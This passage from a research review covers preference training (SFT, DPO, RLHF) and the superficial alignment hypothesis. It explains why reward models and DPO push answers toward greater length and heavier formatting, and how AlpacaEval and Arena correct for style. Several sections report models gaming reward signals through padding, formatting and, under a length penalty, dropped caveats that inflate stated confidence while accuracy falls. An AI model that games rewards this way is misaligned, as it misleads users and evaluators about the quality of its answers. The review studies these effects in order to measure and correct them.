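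*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found that the wording of the instructions can make an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the mistakes of twelve models on GSM8K-style problems in eleven languages, and native speakers judged 179 of the same answers. One label was for answers in which the model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between Claude and the native speakers was 0.93 on whether an answer was correct and 0.09 on whether this label applied. Half of all the wrong answers fitted more than one label.

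Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions the humans had received. Its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two human groups. So a language model can apply such a label sensibly, but a different prompt can produce very different counts. "Reasoning error" is a broader and easier category than the one in this test, and Raghavendra and colleagues' labels may well be better. But we still can't tell from those labels precisely how much of the improvement was in reasoning and how much was in arithmetic.

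The main conclusion doesn't depend on the reasoning labels. It's easy to check whether an answer follows a fixed layout, and the GSM8K answer key shows which answers are wrong. If the layout stops improving after 100 examples while accuracy keeps rising, the later accuracy gains come from something other than layout. On GSM8K, correct answers also usually come from sound working. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a faulty step in only 7 of 200 solutions with the right final answer.

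This is good evidence that more than style changes, but it isn't evidence of a new capability, because the base model might solve the same problems if given many tries. Raghavendra and colleagues also leave that possibility open, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

In a later summary of the research, Raghavendra describes step-by-step working as a style that a little SFT can teach, and says that it gives the model the ability to reason, though not always correctly. But if style is whatever can vary without affecting correctness, working in steps is more than style, because a model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next line.

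### Adding preference pairs

All of these results come from demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran a similar experiment with preference pairs. They split budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO in different proportions, and trained small Llama and Qwen models separately on maths, instruction following, summarisation and general helpfulness.

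With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations alone worked best. With more, it helped to make a growing share of the examples preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Performance that levels off with one kind of data can therefore improve again with another. In maths, however, even the best mix was only modestly better than SFT alone.

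Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in maths. DPO's reference model was then the base model, which often answered maths problems with a bare word or phrase. The researchers checked 50 GSM8K answers by hand. After DPO on 10,000 examples, the model showed its working more often, but it didn't follow the requested format and its accuracy hardly improved. Using 10% of the same budget for SFT first fixed the format and greatly improved accuracy. Across such experiments, using a small share of the budget for SFT improved results on tests like GSM8K by 15–20%.

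This makes it harder to dismiss format as superficial. The model learned the format from about 1,000 demonstrations, and without it the preference pairs helped little. The researchers also lowered β, which lets DPO move the model further from the reference model, and maths scores rose slightly. That fits their explanation that the base model's tendency to answer without steps was limiting training.

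### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a few examples often don't bring a model to its best score. They still defend the hypothesis, but they restate it in terms of task complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on a task. If the program can use a pretrained model, the definition is

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

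where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights without counting them towards its own length. In words: look at every program that reaches the target with the model's help, and take the length of the shortest one.

Without the pretrained model, a program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would need to interpret English, plan the steps and carry them out, so it would presumably be enormous. With a good pretrained model, it might need only a few lines. The new version of the hypothesis is that many useful tasks that are otherwise complex become simple with the pretrained model.

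Nobody can calculate task complexity exactly. It generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no algorithm can compute that length for every string. Researchers can only set an upper bound by finding a program that works. If a 5,000-bit program scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, but the true value could be 500.

An upper bound on a task's complexity can show that the task is simple with the model, but not that it is complex without the model, because that requires ruling out every short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and measure only the complexity with the model. Their claim that the task is complex without the model rests on common sense, which seems fine for maths word problems.

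### Turning examples, weights and prompts into programs

The definition has the advantage of putting very different experiments on one scale. LIMA used a few examples, URIAL used a prompt, and other researchers have adapted models by training a tiny number of extra weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each approach into a Python program and measure its length:

- A data program contains training examples, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it predicts well takes up little space. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten.
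- An adapter program contains a small set of extra weights to plug into the model, normally at 16 bits per weight. The data that produced the weights doesn't count, because the finished program no longer needs it.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, which it puts in front of every question.

A program's length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, data programs among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

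The team tested three open base models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3, on GSM8K, IFEval and translation from English to French. Without any adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. Adding a program changed that dramatically:

| Base model and test | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B, GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
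| Olmo3-7B, GSM8K | about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B, IFEval | about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3, GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% |

In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

In data and prompt programs, the script alone takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits. In the 4,358-bit program, that leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits, or 80 to 190 bytes, for the examples or prompt. A maths course wouldn't fit in that space even with excellent compression, so Olmo3-32B must already have had nearly everything it needed for those problems.

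The SmolLM3 figure of 6.2 gigabytes is an upper bound and probably a huge overestimate, so it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears. The "program" it measures is in effect a complete replacement model, with 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, or roughly 50 billion bits. Those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to around 30 million bits. A program containing that dataset and the training recipe should be able to recreate the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length.

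### Before and after post-training

The team also ran the measurements on models with random weights and on models that had finished post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The random model reached 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because even nonsensical text can satisfy a rule like "do not use commas".

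Post-training then made good scores reachable with much shorter programs. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. For the finished assistants, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had very little effect on scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what the model had learned in pretraining.

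That reading calls for caution because the post-training data for both models contained training material for GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3's included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training problems and exercises based on IFEval's rules. A model already trained on material for a test would be expected to need only a short program to do well on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they tried to separate it out by running two other tasks.

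The later training was also large. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens and followed a middle stage of 3.2 trillion tokens, which the base version in this comparison doesn't include. The later training also raised the best scores, in addition to making scores reachable with shorter programs. SmolLM3's best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Program lengths can't show whether the extra 24 points in maths come from abilities that the shorter experiments failed to bring out or from something new the model learned during the later training.

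### How small is small, and how high is high?

The new definition doesn't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial, or how high a score it must reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose these thresholds, so they report the whole curve of lengths and scores.

Both sides can find support in the same curve, depending on which accuracy they choose as the target. With Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, the first 4,358 bits add more than 40 points, but gaining the next six takes a program about 275 times as long. The adaptation needed to reach 70% is superficial by any standard. Reaching 78% takes as much information as a small photo, which still isn't much. The team found no program of any size that reached 90%.

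Raghavendra and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. A hundred examples bring out a good deal of maths performance, and further gains take more and more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition because the last few points on a task may need any amount of information. This answers the claim that slowly rising scores refute the hypothesis.

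The revised hypothesis predicts less than the original. On the critics' reading, the original implied that scores would level off after a small set of examples. An experiment could prove that wrong, and for maths it did. The revised version would be undermined if useful scores always needed gigabytes of adaptation, but a defender can accommodate any weaker result by lowering the target or allowing a longer program. It works better as a way to compare models and methods than as a claim that can be true or false.

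The paper also supports its claim by comparing kilobytes or megabytes of adaptation data with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, around 32 terabytes for SmolLM3. This slightly overstates the gap, because the adaptation data is compressed by a model that already predicts it well, while the pretraining text is uncompressed. The gap would still be vast in a fair comparison.

### What a short program says about "only style"

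Program length measures how much information an adaptation adds, but not whether that information is knowledge or style. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, and a model that has never seen the number can't produce it reliably without them, so those bits are new knowledge. A house style with hundreds of arbitrary rules about spelling and layout could take thousands of bits without ever making an answer more correct.

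The 4,358-bit program is far too short to teach maths, so it strongly supports the claim that the ability came from pretraining. But it also raised accuracy against an answer key by more than 40 points. Part of that gain could be correct answers that the grader had previously missed. The rest is a gain in first-try competence, which makes it elicitation. The new definition keeps the original idea about pretraining but drops the one about format, so evidence for the new definition doesn't show that alignment changes only style.

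Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't build any programs out of preference pairs, but we can roughly estimate how much space a small preference dataset would take. Suppose it has 5,000 pairs, each 600 tokens long, and the model can compress the text to about one bit per token. The whole dataset then takes 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes, about an eighth of what Olmo3-7B needed for its best IFEval score. By this measure, anything the model learned from the pairs would count as superficial, whether it was a formatting habit like using bold headings or a skill like algebra.

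## Why does preference training make answers longer and more formatted?

A few thousand preference pairs can teach a model a skill or a formatting habit, and they very often teach the formatting habit. After preference training, models tend to write longer answers with more lists and bold text, even for users who don't want this. One cause is that people and LLM judges tend to choose the longer answer when they label the data, so length helps predict the label. The other is that the DPO loss adds up a score over every token of an answer.

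### Length predicts the label

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well one can predict the chosen answer in a pair by always picking the longer one. This rule was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human-labelled pairs of answers to general questions. It was right for 59.6% of 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs labelled by upvotes, and for 63.1% of the 40,000 pairs of machine-written dialogue in RLCD. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reward model trained on WebGPT was right only 61.5% of the time, so the length rule alone achieves about half of that model's improvement over chance.

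LLM judges seem to prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models, the answers users chose averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected averaged 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 for AlpacaEval, the chosen answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239.

An answer can be longer because it contains more useful information, so these gaps don't prove that anyone is biased. Changing only the layout is a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers for each of several features, removed that feature from a copy of each answer, and had GPT-4 compare the two versions. GPT-4 preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

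*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared preference models with human judges. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The team then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Preference models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time.

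The models' 89.5% preference for structure isn't comparable with the 65.5% preference in the training pairs, so the gap doesn't show that the models inflated it. Answers in the training pairs also differed in content, which dilutes any effect of layout. In the controlled pairs, people mostly preferred the structured versions too, and the reward models' choices differed least from theirs on structure. They differed much more on jargon and vagueness, where the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time.

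Geng and colleagues have perhaps the clearest evidence that labels alone can lengthen answers. They labelled one large set of answer pairs, written by two small models, in two ways. One method always marked the larger model's answer as chosen, and the other used GPT-4o's judgement. The labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval than the model trained on the other labels. The team attributes this difference to GPT-4o's tendency to choose longer answers.

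Very few preference pairs are needed to make a reward model favor formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues removed all the pairs containing bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added back some in which only the chosen answer had bold text. Adding pairs equal to 0.7% of the data, at most about 500, raised the reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. A small preference dataset could easily contain 500 such pairs by accident.

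The team then used these reward models to label answers from a Llama-3 chat model and trained that model on the results with DPO. The chat model already used plenty of bold text and lists, and it used more after training. This happened even with the reward model trained only on the filtered data, so deleting the formatted pairs was not enough to prevent it.

### How length enters the DPO loss

In the DPO loss, the score $s(y)$ of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

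$$s(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer tokens before it. The sum is not divided by $|y|$.

Suppose training has raised the probability of every token by about 1%, in good and bad answers alike, so that the average log-ratio is 0.01 per token. A 200-token answer then has $s = 2$ and a 400-token answer has $s = 4$. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.2 and 0.4. If the longer answer is the chosen one, the margin is 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The margin comes entirely from length and would be zero if both answers were 200 tokens long.

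If the longer answer is the rejected one, the margin is −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.80. When the longer answer is preferred in half the pairs, the average loss is 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.693 at the start, so the model gains nothing by favouring length. But if the longer answer is preferred in 60% of pairs, the average falls to 0.678. Even the 55.7% from WebGPT would bring it below the starting value. So the sum over tokens doesn't favour long answers by itself, but it gives the model an easy way to lower its loss when most of the labels favour the longer answer.

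Preference training can make answers longer by making the model slightly less likely to stop after each sentence. This makes long answers more likely relative to short ones, because a long answer requires the model to continue more times.

The example assumes that the average log-ratio is positive. DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both answers, and then the long answer's score falls further. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a general proof that DPO's training is sensitive to length. Some developers avoid the problem by dividing each answer's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens, which in the example gives both answers a score of 0.01 and removes the margin.

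### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

The first detailed measurements came from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the three datasets above, all larger than a small preference dataset. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the overall rise came from longer answers.

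| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the improvement on Stack Exchange, but this may have been because the model's answers were already close to the length limit.

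In the most striking experiment, shown in the last row of the table, the team replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The win rate, as scored by an LLM judge, was about the same as with the full method. The human preferences used to train the reward model therefore added almost nothing to the win rate.

The judge was responding to more than length, however. The researchers also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers guess that a penalty for drifting from the SFT model blocked padding such as repetition, so the model lengthened its answers by making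 them more descriptive.

They also found a reason why a weak bias in the labels can have such a large effect. Their reward models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs the models ranked wrongly. The models seem to have learned mostly from a few easy pairs.

### DPO answers came out twice as long

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two standard human-labelled datasets. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. Yet DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range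 of the training data.

On the dialogue data, answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the pairs. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, while length kept growing. Developers had noticed before that DPO seemed to finish learning very quickly, and Park and colleagues suspect that it was mostly learning to write longer answers.

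Their remedy adds one term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\Big)$$

The lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are fixed by the dataset, so the plus sign doesn't train the model to write longer answers, even though it appears to reward them. When the chosen answer is longer, the new term supplies part of the margin, and training on that pair changes the model less. A shorter chosen answer starts with a reduced margin, so the model has to change more to make up the difference. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, one of the values the team used, and a pair of answers of 200 and 400 tokens, the pair's gradient at the start of training is about seven times as large if the short answer is the chosen one.

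With this term, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a decent result because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. Among models whose answers had the same average length, the regularised ones had win rates close to 20 points higher than the ordinary ones on dialogue and 15 points higher on summaries. On dialogue, the regularised model also kept improving throughout two passes through the data.

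One of their measurements complicates the simple explanation based on sums over tokens, because the strong length bias appeared only on answers outside the training data. DPO implies a reward for each answer, equal to $\beta s(y)$ apart from a constant for each prompt. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data. On answers that the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward.

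### A preference is a direction

Geng and colleagues isolated this kind of overshoot in the experiment with bold headings. After training on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model went from about six headings per answer to 81.1.

All the training answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with instructions to include an exact number of bold sections, so the chosen answers didn't come from a better model. The researchers also used length-normalized DPO, so the sum over tokens can't be responsible. But a figure as extreme as 81.1 is probably not typical. Every prompt asked for bold sections, which made headings unusually easy to learn. The dataset had 16,384 examples, somewhat more than a small preference dataset, and the researchers picked the training settings that worked best on a validation set.

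SFT on the three-heading answers lowered the number of headings because it pulls the model towards its examples. A preference pair doesn't give the model a number of headings to match. Its two answers are about equally fluent and on the same topic, so most of what they share cancels out when the loss subtracts one score from the other. The remaining difference favours more headings, so training raises the model's count from its starting point of about six.

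The preference pairs set no limit on how long or heavily formatted answers become. Suppose the model learns to assign a fixed reward to each extra heading, and that this doubles an answer's relative probability. If three-heading answers had a probability of 20% before training and ten-heading answers 1%, three-heading answers were 20 times as likely. Seven extra headings multiply the relative probability by 128, so after training ten-heading answers are more than six times as likely as three-heading ones. The loss on the original pairs keeps falling as the reward per heading grows, because no pair includes a rejected answer with 40 headings. Only the end of training and the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model limit the change.

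Overshoot can be helpful. In a mathematical model of the process, Geng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. The classifier learns nothing from examples on which the teachers agree, because their labels cancel out. When they disagree, the better teacher is right more often, so on average the classifier moves towards the correct labels. Geng and colleagues proved that the classifier can usually improve this way even if it starts out better than both teachers, provided that training stops before it absorbs their errors.

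Whether overshoot helps therefore depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. Overshooting toward correctness does little harm, because a maths answer can't be more than fully correct. But length and formatting have no upper limit, so a model that overshoots on them can keep adding paragraphs and lists.

### Training on the first 40% of an answer

If length and layout carry much of the signal, a reward model might not need the whole answer to score it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the opening part of each answer in three preference datasets. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

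| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |

On two of the three datasets, reward models trained on only the first 40% of each answer beat those trained on full answers. On UltraFeedback, they did slightly worse. With only the first 25%, reward models did much worse on all three datasets. Cutting human-written answers to 40% made almost no difference. Each dataset had tens of thousands of pairs.

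The result also held for DPO. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 21.5% to 24.9%, whether they used full answers or only the first 40% of each. In a separate pair of models, the DPO version differed most from its reference model in the early tokens and less and less after that, much as Lin and colleagues had found between aligned and base models.

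So the start of an answer often contains enough information to predict the label. Judges may be reacting to surface features such as a friendly opening or an early list, but quality also shows early. The first 40% of the chosen answer to the pencil problem reads roughly "Four packs contain 48 pencils, which leaves two", while the first 40% of the rejected one reaches only "50 ÷ 12 is". Neither fragment contains a final answer, but the first already mentions the leftover pupils.

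With this method, a reward model could also still use length as before, because each answer keeps 40% of its tokens. Answers of 400 and 200 tokens become 160 and 80, so the longer one is still twice as long. Cutting every answer to the same number of tokens would separate the two explanations better. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve scores while taking models further from what people value.

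### Removing length bias during training

Singhal and colleagues tried many fixes, including explicit length penalties, skipping long answers and a stronger penalty for departing from the SFT model. When they changed the reinforcement learning, answers still grew longer than the SFT model's in every run that worked, and several runs failed to learn. Changing the data was more promising but unpredictable. They balanced the pairs so that long and short answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, this produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, which beat the standard method's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

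Others changed the reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a large reward model together with a small one that received scrambled input. The small model could learn little except simple patterns such as length, which left the large one to learn the rest. They then discarded the small model. For DPO, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a modified loss made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance, especially in reasoning. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the padded or jargon-filled version was the rejected one. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

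Only one of these projects, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), started from a small preference dataset, 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The team then ran further rounds in which the model wrote and labelled its own pairs for 5,000 new prompts at a time. With ordinary methods, the mix of features behind the preferences drifted further from the original data over the rounds. The team's method holds that mix steady by telling the model which features to aim for in each answer. It also reduced the growth in length, although they hadn't designed it to.

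Reducing one bias can make another worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a general problem. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, with a penalty for each token in the answer. At the highest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long instead of 204. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only has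 to choose an option, didn't change.

The researchers explain that caveats take up words and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident, so when length is penalised, dropping caveats is an easy way to keep the reward high. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence, but not all of the 15-point drop in accuracy. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to recall facts before committing to an answer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also used reinforcement learning with a fairly heavy length penalty, so DPO with a mild length correction might behave differently.

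Standard checks would miss this kind of failure. Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but a model trained with it will write answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't use any score computed on the fixed set to distinguish a real fix from a shifted bias, even if they know the true quality of every answer in it. They also retested a published correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. For individual prompts, four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter answers, and using one of the five to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases had measured how confident the trained model's own answers had become.

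## How much of a gain remains when length and format are held equal?

After preference training, a model usually writes longer answers and wins more comparisons. To separate out the role of length, evaluators estimate how strongly judges favour longer answers and subtract that effect. In the few published comparisons that report both raw and corrected results, part of the gain from DPO remains. But the correction doesn't account for other kinds of style, and it can also remove credit for real quality.

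### How AlpacaEval subtracts length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for answer length. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

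To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from several terms added together:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{\operatorname{std}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

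- $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The sum inside it is on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of winning and positive numbers mean more than 50%.
- $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the model and of its rival (the "baseline").
- $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the rival's. Dividing by the standard deviation puts it on a common scale, and the tanh function flattens it, so that going from long to very long counts for little.
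- $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length for this model.
- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the rival, and the two $\psi$ terms measure how much that difficulty affects each model.

The regression can estimate $\phi$ because the gap in length varies from one instruction to the next. If the model wins more often where its answer is relatively long, $\phi$ is positive. To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set $\Delta$ to zero. The tanh of zero is zero, so the length term vanishes:

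$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a new model is as good as the model it is compared with, so the model term is 0, and the instruction term is also 0. The new model writes longer answers, which gives it a length term of 0.46 on a typical prompt. Its odds of winning are $e^{0.46}$, or 1.58 to 1, so its raw win rate is 1.58 / 2.58, or 61%. Removing the length term makes the odds 1 to 1 and the corrected win rate 50%. If the new model were slightly better, with a model term of 0.2, its raw win rate would be 66% and its corrected win rate 55%.

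### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. A model's knowledge is the same either way, so a good measure of competence shouldn't change much.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
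| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-corrected win rate by only 10. The correction almost eliminated the difference for Mixtral, but it reduced Claude 2.1's only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5 to 6. Either the regression used for the correction missed some of the effect of length, or asking for detail improved the answers in ways other than length.

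The corrected scores also agreed better with the votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Someone who knows the correction formula can exploit it. In one attack, Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the rival's and about as long. The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, with no noticeable effect on models that weren't exploiting the formula.

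This penalty may make the correction too weak for some preference-trained models. If a model's answers are longer than its rival's by about the same amount on every prompt, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate an advantage due to length from one due to quality. The penalty then makes the regression attribute most of the advantage to the model term. DPO often makes answers longer on all prompts, so a corrected win rate could still include some reward for length.

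### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by human votes. Its ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and sets the probability that model A beats model B to $\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B)$. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, published rankings that also took style into account. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds one more term:

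$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ gives the weight of each. The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so a 20-token difference has a value of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length separately for each model, but Arena's uses one set of style weights for all models.

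Length had by far the largest effect. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. LMArena counted the emojis in each answer and used a Gemini model to classify its tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still helped when LMArena left the formatting features out of the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

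Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users type prompts like "Roast me". Those users asked for an insulting tone, so a correction that treats it as mere style would penalise the model for following instructions.

As of late 2026, Arena still appears to use the original style control, without emojis or sentiment. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking model includes extra features for style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the rankings, supports this. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has no entry on sentiment or emojis between July 2025 and October 2026. In August 2025 the site switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affects search answers differently, which implies that style control is the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections for a new kind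 of vote. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

A ranking can change a lot depending on which features are controlled for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. OpenAI's o3 ranked ninth with no controls, fifth with a control for formatting, tenth with a control for length, and ninth with all the controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth with the control for length.

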